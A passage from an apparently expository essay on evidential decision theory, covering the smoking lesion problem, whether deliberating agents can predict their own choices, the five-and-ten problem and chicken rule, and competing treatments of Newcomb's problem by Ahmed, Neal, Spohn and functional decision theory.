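Shared structure matters even more if she has to learn the numbers. Nobody in the records was intervening, so if her model has a separate table for each regime, with nothing in common between them, the records provide no information about what happens when she sets herself to smoke. If she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible cancer rate as equally likely, her probability of cancer stays at 50% whether she smokes or refrains, however many records she reads. Smoking scores −49 and refraining −50, so she smokes for the pleasure. She would do the same even if the records showed that smoking kills, and the guest at the cliff would likewise drink.

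With Lattimore and Rohde's shared parameters, the same uniform priors give sensible results. To estimate each rate, she adds one imaginary case of each kind to the recorded ones. For instance, 200 cancers in 400 smokers with the lesion become 201 in 402, and 5 in 100 smokers without it become 6 in 102. Her probability of cancer is 27.9% if she sets herself to smoke and 35.0% if she sets herself to refrain, close to the 27.5% and 35% she would get from unlimited data.

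In a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule*, Lattimore and Rohde (2019) admit that this method, which uses a single model of the records and the new case, is more cumbersome than a causal graph with Pearl's rules and takes more computation. However, it also measures how uncertain the estimates are, and it still gives an answer when the data are not enough to determine the effect of an intervention.

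The smoker could easily be in that position. Suppose the records include only who smoked and who got cancer, because nobody has tested for the lesion. She knows that 41% of smokers got cancer, but not how many of the non-smokers would have got it if they had smoked. That could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the rate if everyone smoked could be anywhere from 20.5% to 70.5%. Likewise, the rate if nobody smoked could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Smoking then scores between −69.5 and −19.5, and refraining between −60 and −10. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges. Her answer depends on what she believed about the lesion before seeing the data, and a causal decision theorist with the same records would be no better off.

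## Reasoning about a choice one can already predict

The smoker may know that she follows EDT, a fact about her that no records contain. If she also knows her credences and utilities, she can predict her choice. People who discuss the problem online often argue that this knowledge is enough to solve it.

### The consistency argument

Yudkowsky and Soares called the problem unfair to EDT because smoking can't be correlated with the lesion in a population where everyone follows EDT. The consistency argument applies the same point to a single agent. Suppose the lesion doesn't affect her credences or utilities. These and her decision rule determine what she does, and all three would be the same with or without the lesion. If she knows this, she would contradict herself by treating her act as evidence of the lesion.

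The argument doesn't work if the lesion changes what people want, because followers of EDT who have the lesion might then smoke while those without it refrain. That case needs the tickle defence. The argument also assumes that the lesion doesn't affect who follows EDT. If the lesion forced everyone who has it to smoke, only people without it could follow a rule that recommends refraining.

Even with these assumptions, the argument supplies only part of what she needs. Her overall credence in the lesion must be an average of her credences conditional on each act, w if she smokes and v if she refrains:

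P(L) = w × P(S) + v × P(not S)

Naive EDT's figures of 0.8 and 0.2 are consistent with P(L) = 0.5 only if she thinks she is equally likely to smoke or refrain. If she is sure that she will refrain, v must be 0.5. Refraining then scores −35 rather than −20, so the consistency argument's conclusion that naive EDT overrates refraining is correct.

But w drops out of the equation when P(S) is zero, so it could be anything. The usual definition of conditional probability doesn't help, because it would have her divide by zero. Even if no follower of EDT smokes, it doesn't follow that one who *did* smoke would have a 50% chance of having the lesion.

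To find w, she has to suppose that she does what she is almost sure she won't do, and ask how that could have happened. She might have made an arithmetic mistake, or the lesion might have overridden her reasoning. These explanations give very different values for w.

### Three ways to slip

She has good reason not to give smoking a probability of exactly zero. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) argues that a rational agent needn't be certain of her own rationality, since her evidence for it is never conclusive and she might stop being rational before she acts. Game theorists make a similar allowance when they assume that any player may "tremble" and make an unintended move.

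So suppose she expects to do one act but thinks there is a small chance she will slip and do the other. The lesion has a probability of 0.5, and smoking protects against cancer as before.

| She expects to | Chance of a slip with the lesion | Chance of a slip without it | Cancer if she smokes | Cancer if she refrains | Smoking scores | Refraining scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refrain | 0.01 | 0.001 | 45.9% | 34.9% | −44.9 | −34.9 |
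| smoke | 0.001 | 0.01 | 27.6% | 14.5% | −26.6 | −14.5 |
| do either | the same | the same | 27.5% | 35% | −26.5 | −35 |

The top row can be worked out from 200,000 hypothetical agents like her, all of whom expect to refrain and half of whom have the lesion. Of the 100,000 with the lesion, 1,000 smoke anyway, as do 100 of the 100,000 without it. So 91% of those who smoke have the lesion, compared with just under 50% of those who refrain. Smoking is therefore worse news for her than under naive EDT, where the figure for smokers was 80%.

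In the middle row, people without the lesion are the ones who tend to slip, so refraining is very good news. EDT therefore recommends refraining to an agent who expects to smoke, and once she realizes this, she can't go on expecting to smoke. An agent in the top row expects to refrain, and EDT recommends that she do so. Refraining is thus the only choice that a follower of EDT can consistently predict if the lesion influences slips in this way, while smoking is the only such choice if slips have nothing to do with the lesion.

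Making slips rarer doesn't change this. If the chances in the top row were one in a million and one in ten million, 91% of the agents who smoked would still have the lesion, because only the ratio of the two chances matters. When she expects to refrain, EDT recommends refraining if the lesion makes a slip into smoking more than about 2.2 times as likely. In the plain version of the problem, about 1.1 times is enough.

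She can't use the consistency argument to work out which row she is in. The argument assumes that her decision rule is the same with or without the lesion, but when she slips, the rule doesn't determine what she does. The lesion tends to make people smoke, so it is natural to suspect the lesion when someone smokes against her own calculation.

She can condition on her decision to deal with slips that occur after it, as in Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen, but this doesn't deal with slips in her reasoning. For a careful person, the most likely of these is perhaps an arithmetic mistake, which should be about as common with the lesion as without it, in which case the bottom row applies. But she needs to know that her own mistakes are about equally common either way, and she probably hasn't made enough of them in this situation to check.

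### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her choice

All of this assumes that she can have a credence about whether she will smoke while she is deciding whether to smoke. Several philosophers deny this, and Isaac Levi summarized their view as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the thesis that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. On the weak thesis, an agent doesn't give probability zero or one to any option she is choosing among, so a smoker who is certain that she will refrain would no longer have a choice to make. On the strong thesis, an agent gives her options no probabilities at all, so the smoker couldn't have even the small credences in the table.

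In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis with an argument about betting. Normally, someone's credence in an event determines the odds at which she will bet on it. Suppose refraining is better for the smoker by 20. If she can pay 25 for a bet that returns 50 if she smokes, she accepts, because betting and smoking gains her 25, which outweighs the 20 she loses by smoking. If she can pay 5 for a bet that returns 10, she declines, because she would gain only 5. The odds are the same in both cases, so no betting odds correspond to her credence that she will smoke.

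Rabinowicz replies that she should accept the larger bet only if she is sure that she would then smoke, and under the weak thesis she cannot be sure. He grants that offering someone a bet on her own choice can change how likely she is to make that choice. But this shows only that such bets are a bad way to measure the credence. Hájek gives an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. He has that confidence before anyone offers him the bet, even though the offer would destroy it.

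Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal such a credence in principle. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on her own act without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. Because she doesn't know which, the agreement gives her no extra reason to act either way. If she judges each agreement by its worst expected result, the only price she accepts for a bet that pays 100 is 100 times her credence.

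Levi has a different argument, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose an agent prefers one act to another, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she does the act she prefers. She can accept the bet and do the act, so she should be willing to pay anything up to 10 for it. If credences equal betting odds, she must then be certain that she will do what she prefers. By the weak thesis, the other act is no longer an option. A principle of rational choice would therefore never rule out any option, because the inferior acts would have stopped being options before she applied it. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has credences about which act she will choose.

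Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but would be foolish to accelerate if he doubted he would change lanes. Levi answers that an agent who chooses the bet and the act together has no room for such doubts, and that if she wonders what she will do after accepting the bet, she is predicting her act and not deliberating about it.

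Hájek disputes the step from being rational to being certain of what one will do. An agent may doubt that she will act rationally. Even if she has no such doubt, she may need time to work out which act is rational, and until then she can give each act some probability. She also remains *able* to do what she is sure she won't do. These objections seem strong enough to defeat Levi's argument as a general proof. They are especially relevant to the smoker, who has spent a long time trying to work out what EDT recommends.

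### Looking through the question

In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Yang Liu and Huw Price defend a narrower thesis that doesn't depend on betting. They start from an observation by the philosophers Roy Edgley and Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you think about the weather rather than inspect your mind. Likewise, if you are still deciding whether to smoke and someone asks whether you will, you think about the reasons for smoking, so the question about you becomes a question of what to do.

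They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he wants toast this morning and whether he expects to want it tomorrow. He can answer the question about tomorrow by considering his habits. But if she asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today, she has asked the same thing twice.

Liu and Price allow the agent to have a tentative intention and to know about it because she has been deliberating. But they exclude a credence about her present choice that she bases on evidence about herself, as an observer would. Hájek finds this odd, since an agent usually has more evidence about her choice than observers do, including slight inclinations that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price answer that she has a special way of finding out what she will do, by deciding, and that this replaces the observer's way.

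Hájek also complains that her credences would have to vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, although she has learned nothing relevant at either moment. Liu and Price compare her to Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She has since found new evidence and is pacing the garden to think it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, and she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure. Real people need time to revise their beliefs, so such gaps are common and harmless.

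The comparison helps us understand gaps in general, but Miss Marple's gap opened because she got new evidence, while the smoker can begin to deliberate without learning anything. Liu and Price explain the smoker's gap by the difference between deciding and observing, so the comparison won't convince someone who rejects that difference.

James Joyce accepts that an agent can have credences about her own acts, but he restricts how she may use them. He treats an intention as a belief that helps to make itself true. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he says that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do it". He also sees no need to ban these credences, because the probability of an act isn't used to calculate its expected utility. Under his Evidential Autonomy Thesis, a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence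 about what she is likely to do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, conclude that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Both accept that a deliberating agent has partly formed intentions and deny that these give her reasons to act, but only Joyce calls these intentions beliefs. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, likewise takes the disputed thesis to be about whether it is rational to take such evidence *into account*, which is a different question from whether the agent has a credence.

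### What happens to EDT's formula

The dispute is substantive for an evidentialist, because in Jeffrey's theory P(L | S) is a ratio with P(S) as its denominator. If the agent has no credence about whether she will smoke, that ratio is undefined, and so is the ratio for refraining. EDT would then recommend nothing in any decision.

Spohn himself suggested, and Rabinowicz and Levi both accept, that the agent can have credences conditional on her acts without having credences in the acts. Rabinowicz requires, roughly, that one could add the missing credences without breaking the laws of probability. This solution keeps EDT's formula but gives up Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which every proposition has a probability. The smoker could still use naive EDT's figures and refrain, so the strong thesis doesn't repair EDT by itself.

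The gaps also spread. Rearranging the equation for her average credence gives a formula that Rabinowicz states in a footnote:

P(S) = (P(L) − v) / (w − v)

If P(L) is 0.5, w is 0.8 and v is 0.2, then P(S) is 0.5. So if she has those three credences, she also has one about smoking. An evidentialist who accepts the strong thesis must therefore give up at least one of them. If w and v are equal, the formula divides by zero and does not determine P(S). She could therefore keep her credence of 0.5 in the lesion and set w and v to 0.5, and EDT would then recommend smoking.

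Spohn and Levi don't have such an easy repair in mind. They accept that the gap extends to every event that the agent considers correlated with her options. The smoker would then have no credence about the lesion while she deliberates, and could keep w and v at 0.8 and 0.2. Hájek thinks such consequences count against the thesis. In his example, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The thesis implies that he can't have any credence about whether she will worry. It would be even stranger for the smoker to lose her opinion about her own birth defect because she is deliberating about smoking. A causal decision theorist could accept this more easily, because smoking is better by at least 6 in the protective version whatever the probability of the lesion.

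If Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek are right that she can have credences about her acts, the ratios are defined as long as neither act has probability zero. Hájek would also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. P(L | S) could then have a value even if she were certain that she wouldn't smoke, but to decide what that value is, she would again have to ask how she would have come to smoke.

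Joyce is right that the probability of an act doesn't enter the formula. But if the agent's credence in the lesion stays at 0.5, w and v can't both stay fixed at different values while P(S) changes. In the table, w is 0.91 when she expects to refrain and 0.50 when she expects to smoke. Her prediction therefore affects how the acts compare, by changing what each act would indicate. The Evidential Autonomy Thesis lets her ignore evidence that she will probably refrain, but it doesn't cover evidence that people who slip into smoking usually have the lesion.

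### The five-and-ten problem

A similar difficulty arises for computer programs that can prove facts about their own code. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and should get as much money as it can. It tries to prove how much it would get from taking each note, then takes the one with the larger proven amount.

Suppose the program finds a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5, which makes the whole statement true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever the part after "if" is false. The program has made an obvious mistake without proving anything false. Such a proof can exist for suitably designed programs. The statement would be true if the program found a proof of it, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that this is enough to make the statement provable.

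An agent who uses credences can make the same mistake. If she is certain that she will take the $5, her credences conditional on taking the $10 are undefined, and she could fill them in by assuming that the $10 note is worthless. Likewise, if she is certain that she will not smoke, she could assume "if I smoke, I have the lesion" and never find out that it was wrong.

The five-and-ten problem is another case of confusing a standing fact about a person with a choice. If you see a stranger take $5 instead of $10, you might infer that he has some reason to prefer it. But when you consider taking the $5 yourself, you shouldn't infer that you prefer it. Similarly, the smoker shouldn't automatically infer from her own choice what she would infer from a stranger's.

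### The chicken rule

One remedy is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. In a comment on Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014), Abram Demski describes an agent that follows a "chicken rule", which makes it do something else if it can prove that it will take a certain action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. If such an agent proves only true statements, it can never prove that it will take the $5, since it would then take the $10 and the proof would be wrong. The agent can't rule out either act in advance, so it can give each a positive probability and calculate its conditional expected utility.

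Demski argues that the rule defeats the tickle defence in a case from Fallenstein that resembles the termite letter. An agent that trades on the stock market sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict what the agent will do emails it to ask for $100 million. As with the letter, the researcher sends the email only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. Once the agent has the email, paying implies that there is no scandal and it loses only the $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so EDT recommends paying. An agent that always pays loses about $100 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

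In this case, the tickle defence would start from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. If the agent knows that it is the kind that pays, it already knows what the researcher predicted, and its act provides no further evidence about the prediction. When it supposes that it refuses, it still believes that the researcher expected payment and that there is no scandal. Refusing then has no downside, so it should refuse, and the reasoning that led it to pay must have been wrong.

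Demski doubts this even without the chicken rule. An agent that supposes it refuses would more naturally imagine a situation in which its reasoning led to refusal and the researcher foresaw that. The rule makes the objection more precise. The agent can't be sure it will pay, because it can't prove that its chicken rule won't be triggered. But it knows that the researcher's prediction is correct whatever it does, so its act is still evidence about the prediction, and it therefore pays.

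The argument seems right about this case. However small the probability of refusing, the researcher would have foreseen a refusal, so refusing always goes with a scandal. But the argument depends on the researcher's accuracy as much as on the chicken rule, and it doesn't carry over to the lesion case. Suppose an agent with the same rule expects to refrain from smoking, and the only way it could smoke is by finding a proof that it will refrain. Whether it finds one depends on its code and has nothing to do with the lesion. This is a harmless slip, the kind in the bottom row of the table, and EDT recommends smoking.

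A person can't use the chicken rule in this form, since nobody can prove theorems about her own brain. She could resolve to do the opposite of whatever she becomes certain she will do, but that would be a bad idea if she had become certain for good reasons. The rule works for a reliable program because the program never has to do the opposite of what it has proved.

### Acts without deliberation

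The online critic of EDT warned that the theory gives good advice only while the agent keeps making an effort. People smoke many cigarettes without that effort. Someone who has smoked for years may light one at a bus stop without noticing.

Most of the arguments in this section don't apply to her at that moment. The consistency argument applies only if her act follows from her calculation, and she made no calculation. Levi allows an agent to predict what she will do when she isn't deliberating about it, and Liu and Price exclude evidence about herself only while she is deciding. If she looks down and finds a lit cigarette in her hand, she has learned the same thing about herself as she would learn about a stranger who smokes. If she knows nothing else, she should be 80% confident that she has the lesion.

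This needn't lead to bad advice. She didn't use EDT to decide whether to light the cigarette, so it made no recommendation. Now that she has noticed, she can choose whether to carry on smoking, and she already has the bad news. If her new choice adds nothing to that news, carrying on scores −40 and stopping scores −50, so she should carry on. But the repair has to work again for this choice. If the lesion makes it harder to stop, stopping would be good news, and she needs a reason to disregard that news.

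Suppose someone deliberates carefully about whether to start smoking, but knows that if she starts, she may be smoking out of habit in a year. Of the people who start, 80% of those with the lesion and 20% of those without it form the habit. If half of the people who start have the lesion, she has an even chance of forming the habit and becoming 80% confident that she has the lesion, and an even chance of not forming it and becoming 20% confident. The average is 50%, the same as her confidence today. The possible bad news is offset by the possible good news, so it gives her no reason not to start.

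Half-attentive acts are the hardest to deal with. She reaches for the packet while telling herself that she is still making up her mind, and she can't tell whether she is deciding or acting out of habit. Her credence that she is really deliberating then plays the same role as her earlier credence that she was intervening, and on the same assumptions it must exceed about 0.70 before EDT recommends smoking. If she deliberates about only one cigarette in ten and can't tell which one, EDT recommends that she refrain every time.

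## What the repair recommends in Newcomb's problem

If the agent is confident enough that she is intervening, EDT recommends smoking, as its defenders wanted. But the same repair applies to Newcomb's problem, where many evidentialists would rather keep the theory's original verdict.

In the standard version, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for people who take one box and people who take both, and let money measure utility. Conditioning on the act gives these scores:

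- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box scores higher whenever the predictor's accuracy, R, is greater than 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, taking one box scores $900,000 and taking both scores $101,000.

Suppose the agent conditions on an intervention, and let m be her credence that the opaque box is full. Her credence stays at m whichever act the intervention sets. The expected payoff is $1,000,000m for taking one box and $1,000,000m + $1,000 for taking both, so taking both is better by $1,000 however accurate the predictor is. A repair that treats every choice as an intervention therefore recommends taking both boxes. If a 90% accurate predictor is equally accurate for people who use this repair, they will average $101,000, while followers of naive EDT will average $900,000.

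Other repairs have the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Eells's tickle defence and Jeffrey's ratifiability each give a version of EDT that recommends smoking but also recommends taking both boxes.

Suppose the agent is unsure whether she is intervening. Let q again be her credence that she is, and assume she is equally likely to take one box or both whether or not she is intervening. If the predictor is 90% accurate about people who aren't intervening, EDT recommends both boxes only if q is greater than 0.99875. In the version of the lesion problem where smoking protects against cancer, the threshold for smoking was about 0.70. An agent with a q of 0.9 would therefore smoke and take one box, which is what many evidentialists want. But this result depends on the size of the prize, so it doesn't give her a principled reason to do both. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the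 same agent would take both boxes, although naive EDT would still recommend taking one.

### A lesion that a predictor implants

Suppose that before the agent was born, a predictor examined her and gave her the cancer-causing lesion if and only if it expected her to smoke. The lesion does not influence whether she smokes. The predictor is right about 80% of smokers and 80% of non-smokers, so in a population with 500 of each, 400 smokers and 100 non-smokers have the lesion. If the cancer risks are also unchanged, every cell of the original population table stays the same.

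Defenders of EDT who discuss this variant online say she should refrain, because the variant is Newcomb's problem with smoking in place of the extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist says she should smoke, as in the ordinary case, because she already has the lesion or lacks it.

The two lesions correlate equally strongly with smoking, since the tables match. Both precede the act, and smoking influences neither. They differ only when we include what the agent knows about herself before she acts. Take the earlier population of 8,000, in which 4,000 people desire to smoke and 3,500 of those smoke. The ordinary lesion is present in 90% of the people with the desire, whether or not they smoke. Suppose the predictor who implants lesions is equally accurate about people with and without the desire. Then the implanted lesion is present in 2,800 of the 3,500 people who have the desire and smoke (80%),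 and in 100 of the 500 who have the desire but refrain (20%).

| An agent who feels the desire | Lesion if she smokes | Lesion if she refrains | Smoking scores | Refraining scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lesion | 90% | 90% | −44.5 | −55 |
| Implanted lesion | 80% | 20% | −40 | −20 |

Let K be everything she can know before acting. EDT sides with CDT if K screens off her act from the lesion, meaning that

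P(L | S, K) = P(L | not S, K).

With the ordinary lesion, her desire is part of K and the two sides are equal. With the implanted lesion, the two sides differ because K includes neither the prediction nor the facts on which the predictor based it. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem includes a condition of this kind, which is that nothing the agent knows, including how her deliberation is going, may change her probability that the predictor was right, given what she does.

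A case can involve a predictor and still fail to meet this condition. If the predictor implants the lesion in exactly those people who will crave cigarettes, an agent who notices her craving knows that she has the lesion. Smoking then scores −49 and refraining −60, so EDT recommends smoking. Conversely, if an ordinary lesion affects how people reason, the act may still be evidence of the lesion even after the agent has noticed all her desires.

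Neal discusses a similar case with boxes, by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle has asked a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. If she gives it a 1% chance of being full whatever she does, taking only that box has an expected value of $10,000 and taking both has one of $11,000, so EDT and CDT each recommend taking both.

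So an evidentialist can smoke and take one box if she conditions on what she actually knows and doesn't assume that she is intervening. EDT's formula recommends both whenever she can detect what the lesion does to her and can't detect what the predictor saw. This conflicts with the view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to Gibbard and Harper, that no rational agent could consistently do both.

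### Why introspection may not reveal the prediction

This is roughly Ahmed's position. He thinks that in realistic medical cases, the common cause works through beliefs and desires that the agent can notice. But someone who faces Newcomb's problem has no evidence that sets her apart in any relevant way from others who have faced it.

An evidentialist in Eells's tradition might object that the agent can also observe her own inclination. Ahmed answers this objection for a prisoner's dilemma, in a passage Neal quotes. Suppose Alice and her partner share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. Alice may know her beliefs and desires at the outset and her inclination at every later stage, but she can find out where her reasoning ends only by deciding. Her decision is therefore still evidence about her partner's. Likewise, if a predictor is good at foreseeing how people's reasoning will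 end, an agent's decision is still evidence about what was predicted.

On Ahmed's view, the verdict depends on how the agent believes the predictor works. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, published in 1992, 40 participants were told, falsely, that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. The visible box held 20 points and the other might hold 250. They were also told that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. According to naive EDT, the expected value of taking only the second box is 230 points and that of taking both is 62.5, and 65% of the participants took only the second box. Ahmed suspects they thought that the program detected their initial inclinations. If so, they already had the evidence it used, and EDT would have recommended taking both. Neal sees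 little reason to attribute that belief to them.

The strongest argument for one-boxing is that, with a 90% accurate predictor, people who take one box average nearly nine times as much money as people who take both. Two-boxers reply that everyone who took one box could have had $1,000 more by taking both, and that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise taking both.

John Pollock defends taking both boxes with a case in which a gene determines the prediction. Once a test has shown the agent which variant she has, she should take both boxes whatever the result, so he argues that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed answers that the two problems differ, because her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, and that assuming symptoms don't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

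This answer is consistent, but it means that an agent who follows EDT would pay almost $399,000 to avoid a free test, assuming that half the population has each variant and that accepting the test is no evidence about her gene. Taking the test and then both boxes is worth $501,000 on average, while taking one box untested is worth $900,000. Neal suggests that EDT would have people pay to *take* a similar test for the lesion, but by the same kind of calculation they would pay to avoid that test too.

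### Whether a predictable choice is a genuine one

An interventionist who counts only interventions as genuine choices can defend taking both boxes without rejecting EDT's formula. If the agent has a genuine choice, nothing the predictor examined settles what she will do, and she gains $1,000 by taking both. If something the predictor examined does settle it, advice can't help her. So the only advice that could help anyone is to take both boxes.

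Pollock reaches a similar conclusion. He says that if some property of the agent fully determines what she does, it may force her to take one box, and she only seems to be choosing. J. L. Mackie likewise thought it pointless to ask what the agent should do if her character has already settled what she will do.

Neal objects that if such a property makes her choice involuntary, it does so whether or not anyone uses it to predict what she does. By this standard, most everyday decisions might not be choices either.

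The interventionist also has more trouble discounting the evidence here than in the lesion problem. There, the smoker could say that the records describe people who took up smoking without much thought, while she is deciding with knowledge of the statistics. In Neal's statement of Newcomb's problem, the earlier players knew the set-up and had plenty of time to think. If the predictor was right about 900 of 1,000 such people, a new player has no obvious grounds for being more than 99.8% confident that she is intervening.

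The interventionist can answer that she doesn't need this confidence, because an agent who asks what to do must *suppose* that she is intervening. Ahmed rejects that premise and holds that she should use her actual credences, which reflect her evidence that people like her are predictable.

### Predictors that someone could build

Neal also recommends taking both boxes, but he doesn't ask the agent to suppose anything false about herself. Ahmed regards Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal replies that EDT and CDT disagree as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, and that someone with enough money and few scruples could build a predictor that accurate.

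Such a predictor sorts people into categories, for instance by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and bases its predictions on the proportion of one-boxers in each category. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population falls into a large category, where 5% take one box. The rest fall into a small category, where 55% do. If the predictor goes with the majority in each category, it predicts correctly for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can bring both rates to about 77% by also predicting "one box" for a random 14% of the large category.

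To get the proportions, the predictor has to watch people choose for real money. It must first deceive them with faked evidence of its accuracy, then adjust the accuracy it claims until its predictions match the claim. Shafir and Tversky's data suggest that this could work. They found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because they chose and tested it on the same 40 people.

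A player who knows her own category and how the predictor treats it is in the philosophy student's position, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her category and has no other relevant evidence, the predictor's 77% accuracy applies to her whichever choice she makes. Her expected payoff is then $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

To show that she should take both anyway, Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor fills everybody's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and nobody's if most would take both. Suppose that the majority is always 80%, and that a player doesn't know which way it goes in her own town. If she sees herself as typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority, so EDT scores one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But consider what people in two such towns, with 1,000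 players each, take home:

| | One-boxers | Average winnings | Two-boxers | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town where most take one box | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 |
| Town where most take both | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Both towns | 1,000 | $800,000 | 1,000 | $201,000 |

Neal points out that the one-boxers in a town can't ask the two-boxers why they aren't rich, because the two-boxers there are always $1,000 richer. An evidentialist can reply that one-boxers are much richer when we count both towns together. This is the same Simpson's paradox as in the lesion table, where smokers did better in each row and worse overall.

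People who smoke because smoking has the better outcome in every row of the lesion table should, by the same reasoning, take both boxes. Neal's argument is strong against them, but weaker against an evidentialist who smokes because she has noticed her craving, since she cannot learn which town she lives in from anything she notices about herself.

Neal and Ahmed can agree on every probability in this example. They disagree about whether a correlation between an agent's act and some other fact gives her a reason to act when she knows that her act has no influence on that fact. Neal and the interventionist recommend the same act, but Neal's agent can be sure that she is predictable and still have a choice to make.

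### Causal reasons for taking one box

Wolfgang Spohn, who had denied that deliberating agents have credences about their options, later argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. As Neal describes the view, the agent has already made her decision when the predictor examines her, even if she has never thought about the question, and thinking it over only reveals a view she already held.

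Her decision can then be a cause of both the prediction and her act. If CDT evaluates the decision, deciding to take one box makes the opaque box likely to be full. At 90% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT. An interventionist who intervenes only on the act gets a different answer, because the intervention cuts the act's link to the earlier decision and leaves the prediction unchanged.

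Spohn's argument also allows the agent to smoke, because nobody's views about smoking cause a congenital lesion. His reasoning differs from Ahmed's in the case of the implanted lesion. A predictor who examined the agent before birth can't have found even a latent decision about cigarettes, so Spohn's argument gives the agent no reason to refrain. EDT still does, because the correlation alone is enough for EDT to recommend refraining.

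Neal rejects the claim that the decision comes first, since people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. The predictor's success doesn't settle this, because the predictor may have found a decision that the agent had already made or foreseen that she would change her mind.

Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box and smoking, but it does so without placing the decision before the prediction. The agent asks which output of her decision function would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, although neither influences the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. The predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides, so when she imagines taking one box, she also imagines the model predicting it. With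 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. She smokes because the lesion, unlike the predictor, contains no model of her reasoning.

They support the distinction by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments: one to take one box, offered before the predictor examines her, and one not to smoke, offered before any cancer develops. She will accept the first, because it makes the $1,000,000 much more likely, and refuse the second, because it does nothing for her health. The two problems therefore differ even by the standards of CDT.

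A private commitment to take one box wouldn't change the agent's height, birthplace or brain volume, so it wouldn't change the prediction made by Neal's feasible predictor. By this test, a predictor who uses categories is more like a lesion than a calculator, and it's unclear that functional decision theory should recommend taking one box. In the implanted lesion case, functional decision theory recommends refraining if the predictor modelled how the agent would reason about smoking, but presumably recommends smoking if the predictor relied on a marker in her blood that she can't observe. Ahmed's EDT recommends refraining in both cases.

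So functional decision theory requires more than the statistical correlation that is enough for Ahmed, but less than the causal dependence that Spohn requires. The interventionist varies the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes no more sense than changing the answer one calculator gives to a sum without changing the answer another gives to the same sum.

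James Joyce and other causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can do this, for example by paying only those who choose the alphabetically first option *because* it comes first. But they think Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds to what the agent will do and not to how she decides. A two-boxer can still say that one-boxers are being paid for a mistake.

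### A predictor that simulates the agent

Neal takes one box in a different kind of case, where the predictor's accuracy is, say, 99.99%. Statistics about categories can't make a predictor that accurate, because a choice may depend on whether a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail, and he assumes the simulation would be conscious and have the same experiences as the person. An agent who knows how the predictor works then can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation.

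If she is the person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds, the expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chooser is the simulation, CDT recommends taking one box, because the simulated choice causally affects what goes into the box. An evidentialist who treats her choice as an intervention takes one box for the same reason. Neal concludes that the appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is no evidence for EDT.

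The argument assumes that the simulation wants the real person to be rich. If the simulation and the real person each care only about their own fate, the simulation gains nothing by taking one box, and CDT again recommends taking both. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who may be the real person.

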